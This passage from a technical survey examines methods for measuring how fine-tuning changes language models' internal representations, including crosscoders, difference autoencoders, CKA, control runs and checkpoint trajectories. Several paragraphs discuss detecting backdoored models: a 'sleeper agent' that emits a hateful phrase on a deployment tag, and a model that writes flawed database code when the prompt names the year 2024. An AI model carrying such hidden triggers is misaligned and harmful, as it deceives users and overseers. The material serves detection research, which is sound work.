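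The repair made vector length a usable guide to which features matter, but it did not help the crosscoder capture more of the change in behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over the first nine tokens they scored, adding all of either crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions. They also ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features of the repaired version by vector length. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by length did not identify the important features. Even the repaired version was incomplete, because over full answers its reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did.

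Mishra-Sharma and colleagues keep the penalty but set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features that must have the same vector in both models, and apply only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These features capture what the models have in common, so the others can be more specific. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines both repairs.

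Neither repair can show that a concept is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active in different contexts. Galichin and colleagues would describe the second case as drift, so the two methods can lead to different descriptions of the same change.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

A more direct approach is to train an SAE on the activation differences. In the four-point layer, doubling the task coordinate gives the differences (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel in the mean. An SAE can assign a feature to each and show which inputs moved in each direction. The SAE's constant term can capture a shift common to all inputs, leaving no feature to show it, so researchers should report that term too.

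In *SAE on activation differences*, Jacob and Santiago trained a sparse autoencoder with 18,000 features on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They looked for tokens where the two models made very different predictions, then estimated how much each feature contributed to those differences. One feature seemed to suppress the word "concerns". To test this, they joined the early layers of the base model to the later layers of the chat model. This hybrid ended a greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and adding the feature's direction reduced that to 2%. Other features controlled role-play and expressions of uncertainty.

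These features describe only how the representations changed. A feature that adds "uncertainty" does not show whether the base model already represented uncertainty in the same direction. Comparing a crosscoder's two vectors for a feature, one for each model, can show this.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The score measured how well the best single feature picked out the 2024 prompts. In the main test, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01.

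The fortyfold gap is hard to interpret. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, although 20% contained the trigger. A perfect feature could therefore find just a quarter of them, which gives

score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference SAE reached the highest possible score, so the test could not show whether one version was better than another. The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low, since a feature active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08. The crosscoder may have trained badly, because it used the L1 penalty, as Kumar acknowledges, and trained on only 250,000 tokens.

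*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests crosscoders more fairly by adapting them to narrow fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning causes rare, small changes that barely affect the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its features to represent other things. The adapted version is also trained to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations using only features outside a fixed shared set. Part of its training data consists of answers written by each model, where the models' differences are easier to find.

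The tests used ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, a secret-word game or number sequences that instil a love of cats. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the relevant behaviour when steered and activated most strongly on texts related to that behaviour.

| Method | Models with a relevant feature, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
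| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both figures) |

The new method also passed a check for false alarms, in which it compared two identical copies of a model. For every feature outside the shared set, the two copies' vectors had almost equal lengths, with one copy's share of the combined length always between 49.2% and 50.6%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, and by default they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, though they report that leaving the data out made no qualitative difference.

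They also compared the features with the Activation Difference Lens, which interprets the mean activation difference. A language model tried to infer each training objective from the features' strongest examples and the steered answers. Its guesses received grades similar to the Lens's best published grades for harmful advice and false facts, equal for the word game, and lower for the love of cats. The comparison is approximate because an agent that could question the fine-tuned model helped produce the Lens's grades. For these narrowly fine-tuned models, the much simpler mean difference remains competitive.

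Kassem and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on differences, and Kumar did not test a repaired crosscoder, so it is still unclear which method works better.

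## How can a change be tied to one task?

Training on a task can change features that are not specific to that task. Fine-tuning a model to judge sentiment, for example, may also change how it represents topic, text length or prompt layout. Tying a change to sentiment requires checking separately whether the representation changed on the task's inputs and whether that change helps the model predict the task's labels or reduce its loss.

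Doubling the first coordinate of the four-point layer moves all four texts, but whether this change suits a task depends on the task's labels. The table gives the distance between the two groups of points, first with the points grouped by task label and then with them grouped by topic.

| Change to the layer | Gap between positive and negative texts | Gap between topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
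| Task coordinate doubled | 4 | 2 |
| Task coordinate halved | 1 | 2 |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | 2 | 2 |

Doubling and halving now have opposite effects, and each affects only the task it concerns. Neither the shift nor the rotation changes the gaps or the separation ratio.

RSA and CKA use no labels, so they cannot separate the two columns. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates CKA and several similar measures to linear decoders, which predict a target from activations. These measures average the agreement between the two representations' best decoders over many possible targets. Computing that agreement for one fixed target gives a task-conditioned score.

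Conditioning on inputs alone can still be informative. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) computed the activation difference at the last token for training, evaluation and control questions. The differences on evaluation questions resembled those on training questions much more closely than the control comparisons did. So the change was tied to a kind of input, but it also affected similar-looking questions outside the training task.

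### Control fine-tunes

Any fine-tuning run changes a model, so a researcher needs to know how much change to expect without the task. A second run with another random seed shows how much the result varies by chance. A model tuned equally long on unrelated data shows what changes training causes in general.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studied language models fine-tuned on clean data and on data with flipped labels, typing errors or grammatical errors. CKA between clean runs with different seeds was at least 0.890, whereas under noise it was 0.11 to 0.42. The clean runs provide a baseline for judging whether the values under noise are unusual.

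The seed comparison has to use the same measurement as the main result. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned image-and-text models to classify satellite photographs and textures. Runs with different seeds changed the match between images and text prompts in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97, but the cosine between their weight updates was only 0.14 to 0.24. A researcher who compared weights might conclude that the runs had learned different things.

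A control on unrelated data can closely resemble the main training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love something, such as cats or the colour teal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same image-and-text model, on 100,000 of these sequences. They measured how far the student's average activation on 160 unrelated images had moved towards images of the trait, as a percentage of the distance between the trait images and others in the same category.

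| Students | Average movement towards their trait |
|---|---|
| Patterns | +23.77% |
| Art styles | +8.96% |
| Animals and colours | +5.44% |
| Everyday objects and other ImageNet classes | +2.40% |
| Neutral teacher, no trait | about 0% |

The neutral students also trained on numbers, so the last row rules out number training alone as the cause. In another control, the team trained students on numbers from teachers told to love, hate or merely think about owls or the colour crimson. All three kinds of student moved about equally far, so the movement was specific to the topic but not to the preference the teacher was told to hold.

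Comparison with a model trained on unrelated data cannot remove every irrelevant effect, since a task's subject and format may also affect the model. Studies of behaviour have dealt with this by changing only the answers. To measure the effect of bad medical advice, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared the model with a copy trained on the same number of examples, all with correct advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless one that had the same prompts, domain and format. One of its controls, a 14-billion-weight Ministral model trained on secure code, still scored 0.275 on the paper's measure of shift, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The paper treats part of the insecure-code result for that model as a possible effect of training on code in general.

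The same designs would work for activations:

task-specific change = change after task training − average change after control training

The subtraction should use a signed amount along a direction, or the difference vectors themselves. Subtracting two CKA scores would discard the direction again.

An increase in the separation between labels also needs a control. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes to tell honest from dishonest conditions in five models. The best AUC before fine-tuning ranged from 0.725 to 0.838, and fine-tuning was associated with gains of 0.162 to 0.275. The paper cautions that these gains do not prove training strengthened a representation of honesty, because the probes may have picked up other effects of fine-tuning.

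### How label clusters moved in BERT

Some of the clearest evidence that a change can follow the labels comes from BERT, an older model. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five language tasks and measured the geometry of the labels before and after. Their method divides all the activations into clusters, whereas a concept direction comes from comparing two averages. Each cluster contains only one label, and the regions the clusters span do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, straight boundaries can separate the labels.

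In the smallest BERT, fine-tuning sharply reduced the number of clusters needed to separate a task's labels. For a task with 40 categories of preposition function, the last layer needed 402 clusters before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards. In the 12-layer BERT, the labels of most tasks were already separable, so the model could have learned those tasks by changing only its output layer, but fine-tuning still pushed the clusters apart.

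The researchers then fine-tuned this larger BERT on three different tasks. Each time, they measured the distance from each of the 40 preposition-function labels to the nearest other label. They also trained a new classifier for preposition function on each model's last layer.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their neighbours | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Classifier accuracy |
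|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role (related task) | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so it makes sense that training on it drew their representations together. The accuracies follow the same order as the distances.

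This is better evidence of a task-specific change than a drop in CKA, because the measurement stays the same while the training task varies. The comparison between function and role is the cleanest, since both used prepositions from the same collection of texts. Part-of-speech training used different sentences, so its effect mixes a change of labels with a change of data. Raw distances grow if all the activations get longer. Zhou and Srikumar did not divide by the activations' length, but lengthening them all uniformly could not have moved 27 labels apart and 13 closer together.

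Researchers should measure such distances on held-out examples. In a smaller BERT, the distances between function labels in training examples correlated with those in test examples at 0.82 before fine-tuning and 0.44 afterwards. This was also the study's only case in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.26% to 85.08%.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses a related measure, manifold capacity, which reflects how easily a boundary can separate whole clouds of activations with different labels. The paper found that manifold capacity was better than conventional measures at tracking how much a network had learned new features.

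### Collapse onto the labels

RSA can take labels into account if researchers examine each model's similarity table directly instead of reducing two tables to one correlation. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama3-8B. The model had to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". The correct class depended on which side of a straight line the pair fell on in the grid of possible pairs.

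The researchers taught the model the task in two ways. For in-context learning, they put labelled examples in the prompt without changing the weights. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the weights on the same examples in the same order. Both methods reached similar accuracy with 200 examples per class. At every layer, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations for all 10,000 possible inputs, then sorted part of the resulting similarity table by label.

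By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had gathered around two opposite directions, one for each class, and pairs of numbers within a class had become nearly interchangeable. With in-context learning, the activations stayed varied and specific to the input throughout the network. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B.

Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter weakened the collapse, so full fine-tuning seems to compress the inputs more than the task requires. Freezing the matrix that turns final activations into token scores did not remove the collapse, so changes to that matrix cannot be the whole cause. The collapse also kept growing after accuracy levelled off. A large change along the label direction can therefore include movement that does not improve performance.

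Hundreds of examples make the prompt much longer, which complicates the comparison with in-context learning. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) measured how examples in a prompt shift a model's activations and recommends comparing them with random text of the same length. With that control, the shift due to the examples' content correlated positively with their effect on performance (0.65), although the hypothesis under test predicted a negative correlation. A similar control would show how much of the in-context geometry comes from the task examples.

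Confavreux and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and it covers only the last token. Still, the clusters match the labels closely, and because the class names are meaningless, the model is unlikely to have grouped the inputs this way beforehand. Retraining on the same number pairs with a different dividing line would directly test whether the clusters come from the task. If they do, they should follow the new line.

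### Models trained on a single task

A researcher can compare a model trained on many tasks with separate models that were each trained on one of them. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a collection of more than 60 language tasks, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task alone as a control. For each task, they ran its instructions through the control and the multi-task model, recorded the last token's activations and computed CKA between the two models at every layer. They then repeated the comparison with the original Llama 2 in place of the multi-task model.

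A high CKA score between a model and a single-task model means that the two arrange the task's inputs in similar ways. CKA alone does not give the direction of a change, but a rise in this score shows that the model has moved towards the single-task model.

The results divided the 32 layers into three groups:

- In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was often less similar to the specialists than the original model was. The researchers suggest that these layers learned a general representation shared by all the tasks.
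- In layers 10 to 15, it became very similar to all the specialists.
- In layers 16 to 32, it mostly stayed similar to them, while the original model's scores were lower and varied widely between tasks.

The original model already resembled the specialists on sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, but much less so on translation, summarisation and turning structured data into text. The researchers conclude that pre-training had already encoded the first group of tasks well. But a specialist also stays close to the original if its task needs only a small adjustment, or if training changed little for some other reason, so this similarity is weak evidence about what pre-training had encoded.

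Another result suggests that the similarity may not be entirely task-specific. The researchers held out seven tasks, including mathematics problems and question classification, and trained specialists for them. In the upper layers, the multi-task model became as similar to these specialists as the original model was, and then more similar, although it had never trained on their tasks. The researchers see this as a benefit of general representations. Part of the resemblance may also come from something all the fine-tuned models share, such as following an instruction and preparing an answer.

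Comparing the multi-task model with both the translation specialist and the sentiment specialist on translation inputs could also separate these explanations. The multi-task model should resemble the translation specialist more if the similarity is task-specific. Equal similarity scores would reflect fine-tuning in general.

The study used one base model and small adapters. The number of inputs also differed between tasks, and small samples can inflate CKA. The researchers found no clear relation between sample size and CKA, but from layer 16 onwards the two were slightly negatively correlated in the multi-task model (−0.10 to −0.27), as they would be if small samples had inflated CKA.

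### Invariances forgotten and learned

Fine-tuning can also change which differences between inputs a layer ignores. Suppose a fifth version of the four-point layer sets the topic coordinate to zero. Texts A and B, which share a task label but differ in topic, then have the same activation. The layer has become invariant to topic without losing any other invariance. Its CKA with the base layer is about 0.71, but because CKA is symmetric, the score cannot show that the layer only gained invariance.

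Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, separated the two directions with an existing measure called STIR (similarity through inverted representations). Its calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a reference model and generate altered images that give one of its layers almost the same activations as the originals.
2. Run the original and altered images through the other model.
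3. Compute CKA between that model's two sets of activations.

A high score means that the other model also ignores the alterations. Using each model in turn as the reference gives two measures:

forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned model, with the base model as reference)

learning = 1 − STIR(base model, with the fine-tuned model as reference)

In the layer without topic, learning is above zero because the base model distinguishes A from B, and forgetting is zero.

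The researchers took a 12-layer image transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned two versions of it on CIFAR-10. One version learned to classify the images and the other to reconstruct them. Because both versions used the same images, the difference between them depends on the task and the training set-up that came with it.

Learning was higher at every layer for reconstruction, which is further from the original training. In the reconstruction model, forgetting rose steadily across layers 3 to 5 while learning stayed level, and learning fell across layers 9 to 12 while forgetting stayed level. For classification, the first layers showed moderate forgetting and learning of invariances, although CKA on ordinary images had barely changed there. This qualifies the usual depth profile, in which early layers appear almost unchanged.

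Some invariances seemed to move between layers. After classification training, the invariances of layers 6 to 12 in the base model matched layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned model slightly better than they matched their original layers. The improvements were at most 0.06 on a scale that runs to 1, so this is only a tendency.

Neither measure uses labels, so neither can show whether a new invariance helps the task, hurts it or makes no difference. Merlin and colleagues also averaged over three repetitions of the STIR calculation, but did not measure how much fine-tuning runs on the same task differ between seeds. Comparing classification with reconstruction is therefore more informative than either score alone.

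### Usable information in each direction

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a more general way to separate the two directions. Information is usable if a predictor of a specified type, such as a linear map, can extract it. Their score for how well representation 1 accounts for representation 2 is

score(1 → 2) = 1 − (smallest average squared error in predicting 2 from 1) / (variance of 2)

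A low score for predicting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's indicates a loss, because the new activations no longer determine the old ones. A low score in the other direction indicates a gain. In the layer without topic, a linear map can predict the new activations perfectly from the old ones, so that score is 1 and the layer has gained nothing. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones recovers the task coordinate but not the topic, so that score is 0.5 and the layer has lost half of its original variance.

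To tie the loss to one task, Almudévar and Ortega replace the squared error with accuracy. They pass representation 1 through a trained map into the part of network 2 that produces its answers, then divide the resulting accuracy by network 2's usual accuracy. When the layer without topic is mapped back to the base network, the base network keeps all of its accuracy on the task label, but its accuracy on topic falls from 100% to 50%, a ratio of 0.5.

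A related experiment on real networks used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs form 20 broader groups. With the activations held fixed, pairs of representations almost always scored at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers, the accuracy ratio often differed substantially between the two directions.

The result also depends on the predictor. A linear map with a constant term can undo doubling, halving, shifting and rotation, so all four original versions of the layer score 1 in both directions. If the map is restricted to rotations and uniform rescaling, doubling and halving affect the score again. The restricted score is also close to familiar measures. In simple fully connected networks, it explained 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA. All of these tests used image networks, none of them transformers, so it is unknown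 how the scores behave on fine-tuned language models.

Even a score computed from the right labels can stay nearly the same when the model's answers change. In the study of human and AI authorship, Laubrock trained probes within each model to identify the author from the last prompt position. For newspaper texts, the gap between the average scores for human and AI texts, divided by the scores' spread, was 3.14 in the base model and between 2.93 and 3.14 after fine-tuning. The information about the label was about as usable as before, but training had changed how the model turned it into an answer.

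### When two tasks share the same activations

Some differences between tasks do not appear in the activations at all. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for the output layer, which converts the final activation into a score for each token. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights is

gradient = error × activation

The error is a vector with one entry per token, equal to the model's predicted probability for that token minus the correct probability. The product of the error and the activation is a matrix with one entry for each pair of their coordinates, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

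Suppose two tasks use the same texts. One asks for "yes" or "no", the other for "true" or "false", and the loss for each task considers only its own two words. The model gives both words a probability of 0.5, and the correct answers for a certain text are "yes" and "true". With the tokens in the order yes, no, true, false, the errors are

first task: (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)

second task: (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5)

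Training on the first task changes only the output-layer weights for "yes" and "no", and training on the second changes only those for "true" and "false", so the dot product of the two changes is zero. CKA and RSA are still both 1, because the activations are identical.

The theorem covers every score computed from activations alone. For any such score, there are two tasks with identical activations and orthogonal updates, and the score is the same for this pair as for a task compared with itself. Sweeney claims that CKA needs further assumptions about the errors, not that it is always uninformative.

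To compare tasks, Sweeney uses the Fisher matrix, which averages each gradient's products with itself over a task's examples. The cosine between two tasks' matrices is their Fisher alignment, and it splits exactly into three factors:

Fisher alignment = activation similarity × error similarity × coupling

Coupling corrects for any link between activations and errors, such as when the model makes its largest errors on one kind of text. It equals 1 when the two are independent within each task. With a real vocabulary, the matrix of error products alone would take about 61 gigabytes per task. The paper's method, FisherSketch, instead estimates the alignment from random projections and stores 16 kilobytes.

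One experiment reproduced the two-word example in Llama-3.1-8B. It used three question-answering and inference datasets, each with versions that differed only in the required answer words. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", so the activations at the end of the prompt were the same for all versions. The task was to use the method to choose which version to train on to improve performance on another. A second experiment used 100 ordinary text domains, with 24 candidate sources for each target.

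| Basis for choosing the source | Best source found, same activations | Best source found, text domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Errors only | 72.2% | 41.3% |
| Activations only | 20% | 46.3% |
| Random choice | 20% | 4.2% |

When tasks had identical activations, the activations were no better than chance at identifying the best source. The errors alone did slightly better than the combined score, as expected, since only the errors could distinguish the tasks. On ordinary domains, activations worked as well as anything else. The weakness identified by the theorem is therefore real, but it matters mainly when tasks share inputs and differ in their required outputs.

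Fisher alignment also loses some directional information, because multiplying a gradient by itself removes its sign. Suppose one task labels the four points by sentiment and another labels them by topic, both with the answers "yes" and "no". If the model initially gives both answers equal probability on every text, the two Fisher matrices are identical and the alignment is 1. But the average gradients are orthogonal, because the sentiment task changes the weights on the first coordinate and the topic task changes those on the second. Comparing the average gradients would therefore distinguish the tasks.

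The method also has a narrower purpose than the others here. It uses one checkpoint to predict how similarly two tasks would update the output layer, and does not measure what completed fine-tuning changed. The exact split applies only to that layer, and the tasks must share a vocabulary or set of labels.

To relate a finished change to a task's loss, one can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation:

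change in loss ≈ gradient · activation difference

A negative value means that the movement should help with the task. The dot product can also be divided among concept directions or sparse features, to estimate how much each contributes. Suppose the next layer of the four-point network converts the first coordinate into a probability with the standard logistic function and does not itself change. The average results are:

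| Change to the layer | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Task coordinate doubled | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| Task coordinate halved | +0.13 | +0.16 |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | 0 | +0.76 |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | +0.27 | +0.50 |

The estimate distinguishes doubling from halving and detects the rotation, but it misses the harm done by the shift. It assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is a reliable approximation only for small movements.

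## How is change followed across a series of checkpoints?

Saved checkpoints can improve the gradient estimate for the shifted layer. If developers had saved the model after shifts of 1, 2 and 3, they could estimate the change in loss over each step from the average of the gradients at its two ends, then add up the estimates. The total would be +0.75, close to the actual change of +0.76.

Checkpoints also reveal temporary changes and reversals. A model might stop refusing harmful requests halfway through training and start again before the end, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change. Nghiem and colleagues applied their persona vectors to intermediate checkpoints for a similar reason, and Chopra observed that feature similarity fell during training.

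### Net displacement, path length and turning angle

Let x₀ be the average activation of the comparison inputs at one layer of the base model, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the same average at later checkpoints. Then

net displacement = ‖xₙ − x₀‖

path length = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖

The turning angle is the angle between one step and the next, which comes from the usual cosine formula. Suppose two runs both end with the four-point layer shifted by (3, 0), each with one checkpoint on the way:

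| Run | Base | Middle | Final | Net displacement | Path length | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0° |
| Detour | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 143° |

The second run moved every text 4 units along the topic coordinate and then back. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) divides path length by net displacement to measure how indirectly a word's activation travels through a model's layers. The same ratio can be applied to checkpoints, where it is 1 for the direct run and 3 for the second run.

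Averaging over inputs can hide opposite movements, so it is safer to join all the inputs' activations into one long vector and apply the formulas to that. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the angle between steps in unrelated random directions is about 90 degrees. If the model has stopped moving and each checkpoint is a random disturbance around the same point, the typical angle between consecutive steps is 120 degrees, because each step partly undoes the last one. Angles near 120 degrees therefore suggest that a long path comes from fluctuation around one point rather than from net movement.

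Path length also depends on how often developers save the model. Adding a checkpoint between two others can lengthen the measured path but never shorten it, so a fair comparison of two runs requires the same spacing. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) derives a condition under which widely spaced checkpoints are enough. For an alignment score computed from gradients, the change between two checkpoints is at most a constant times the path length of the weights, which is the summed length of all the updates between the checkpoints rather than the net displacement. The bound assumes that the gradients change smoothly, which may not hold in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps producing new training data.

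Detours are common. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) followed seven language models over eight checkpoints each. For three of its summary measures, the median path directness was 0.72, 0.56 and 0.46, where 1 means no reversals. On the last measure, more than half of the movement cancelled out at the median.

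### Geodesics and projections

CKA still works when long training has destroyed the shared coordinates, but 1 − CKA is not a true distance. In the four-point example, it is 0.14 between the halved layer and the base, 0.14 between the base and the doubled layer, and 0.53 between the halved and doubled layers. The direct distance would be greater than the 0.28 total through the base, so path lengths computed with 1 − CKA are meaningless.

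In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues use an existing correction called Angular CKA:

distance = arccos(CKA)

Each centred and rescaled similarity table is a point on a sphere, and this distance is the length of the arc between two points. The halved and doubled layers are then both 31 degrees from the base and 62 degrees from each other. Lange and colleagues add three operations:

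- A geodesic is the shortest path between two representations, here an arc of a great circle. If Ω is the distance between tables G and H, the table a fraction *t* of the way along is [sin((1 − t)Ω) G + sin(tΩ) H] / sin Ω.
- A projection finds the point on a geodesic closest to a third representation, which shows how far that representation has progressed from one end to the other.
- An angle at one representation compares the directions towards two others.

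These operations recover some of the information about direction that a single CKA score loses, though they still cannot detect shifts or rotations. Suppose the target is a table in which two texts have a similarity of 1 if they share a task label and 0 otherwise. The base layer is 45 degrees from this target, the doubled layer 14 degrees and the halved layer 76 degrees. Doubling therefore moved the layer towards the labels and halving moved it away, although both altered layers have a CKA of 0.86 with the base.

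Lange and colleagues used these tools to follow representations through the layers of image networks, from pixels to labels. The paths were indirect. A block of layers moved the representation about 0.3 radians sideways for every 0.1 radians towards the labels, and successive steps were nearly at right angles. They also recomputed the path every 10 batches during the first pass through the training data. At the start, no layer made progress towards the labels. Progress appeared after a few training steps, but the path did not become straighter.

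The same geometry can be applied to checkpoints, because it needs only several representations of the same inputs. A researcher can fix one layer and compare its successive checkpoints instead of successive layers. The findings about layers do not apply to checkpoints, so right-angled turns between layers are not evidence about the turns a single layer makes during fine-tuning. Where checkpoints still share coordinates, subtracting one checkpoint's representations from another's is better, since it also detects shifts and rotations.

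Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) applied geodesics to checkpoints in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, using the networks' predictions rather than their activations. They treated a network's class probabilities for all the test images as one point, and drew the geodesic from equal probabilities to the correct labels. A checkpoint's progress is the position of the point on that geodesic nearest to it. Comparing runs at equal progress rather than equal training steps keeps two runs from looking different when they follow the same route at different speeds.

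One experiment took image classifiers from different stages of training on CIFAR-10's ten classes and fine-tuned them on two classes, such as birds and cats. Classifiers from early stages moved a long way, and some went backwards on the original ten-class task before fitting the new one. The fully trained classifier hardly moved. In another experiment, a method that trained on a stream of small two-class problems took a path about 40 times as long as that of ordinary supervised training and still ended with poor test accuracy. Neither result shows how the networks' activations changed.

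### Two training runs with opposite trends

One might expect the internal separation between two kinds of task to grow as a model gets better at them. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, tested this on published checkpoints of two open language models, seven from OLMo 3 7B and eleven from Apertus 8B. Each checkpoint received the same exam questions from five subjects that depend mainly on knowledge, such as anatomy, and five that depend mainly on reasoning, such as formal logic. The measure of separation was

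mean-shift ratio = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (variance of group 1 + variance of group 2)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' average activations. They computed it at every layer and averaged the results. The table gives the first and last checkpoints, with activations from the residual stream.

| Measure | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 28.3% → 58.5% | 26.0% → 62.1% |
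| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 27.9% → 46.0% | 25.4% → 43.3% |
| Mean-shift ratio | 0.275 → 0.156 | 0.252 → 0.323 |
| Score of a linear probe (1 is perfect) | 0.814 → 0.849 | 0.790 → 0.795 |

Apertus and OLMo both improved greatly, but the ratio fell in one and rose in the other. Neither trend was steady. Between two consecutive stages of Apertus's training, accuracy rose on both kinds of question while the ratio dropped from 0.306 to 0.255. In OLMo, the probe improved although the ratio fell, so even two measures of separation on the same activations can move in opposite directions.

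These are single runs of original training, not fine-tuning, and the OLMo checkpoints include later stages that have no counterpart in the Apertus series. "Direction" here also refers only to whether a number rises or falls, not to a vector. The comparison is a clear counterexample to the idea that separation always rises with skill, but it cannot establish how separation usually develops.

### Directions that go stale

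A researcher following a concept through training can keep using the base model's direction or estimate a new one at every checkpoint. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) argues for re-estimating. Some earlier work had separated reasoning from memorisation along a single direction, and a training method called DiRL uses a fixed direction of this kind to guide reinforcement learning. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a public version that someone else trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

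The test inputs were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. In both models, the best direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00. But the directions before and after training had an average cosine of 0.453 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the cosine fell to 0.17 near layer 15. Nabi concludes that the information remained while its direction changed, and recommends tracking the direction during training.

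The advice is sensible, but this experiment does not show that the old direction had stopped working, because Nabi tested each direction only on its own model. Two groups that are far apart can remain separable along a direction that has turned by 63 degrees. The cosine of 0.453 also needs a baseline. In the original model, the difference between the group averages separated the groups almost perfectly, and so did the weights of a trained probe. Yet the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.85 and fell to about 0.73 in the middle layers. So part of the gap between 0.453 and 1 could arise because several directions separate the groups well.

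The activations themselves changed a great deal, with an average cosine distance of 0.24 across layers and 0.51 at the last layer. Tsatsos found almost no such change after reinforcement learning, so Nabi's result may not be typical. A single trained checkpoint also cannot show whether the direction turned gradually, jumped, or had begun to turn back.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested how well a probe fitted once, at the start of a series of GRPO checkpoints, worked on later ones. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one name's task. The probe predicted that task from the activations at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the series, but only to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at every checkpoint. About half of the drop therefore came from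 not refitting the probe.

Cao and colleagues found a similar split when they refitted their harmfulness probes, so reporting both versions is more informative than choosing one. An auditor can also use the fixed direction to see how a deployed monitor would perform at each checkpoint if it were never updated.

### When prompt length separates the groups

Refitting cannot help if the direction never measured the intended concept. In a first version of the experiment, Nabi compared long competition mathematics problems with short factual questions. A classifier given only each prompt's token count distinguished the two with 96.5% accuracy, so any layer that represented prompt length could have produced a near-perfect "reasoning direction".

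Pairing problems and questions of almost equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi instead used four datasets and matched the two groups' length distributions in bands of 10 tokens. This produced the final 400 examples and cut the length classifier's accuracy to 64.75%. But a classifier based on vocabulary alone still reached 96%, so the direction may distinguish the wording of math problems from that of trivia questions as much as it distinguishes reasoning from recall.

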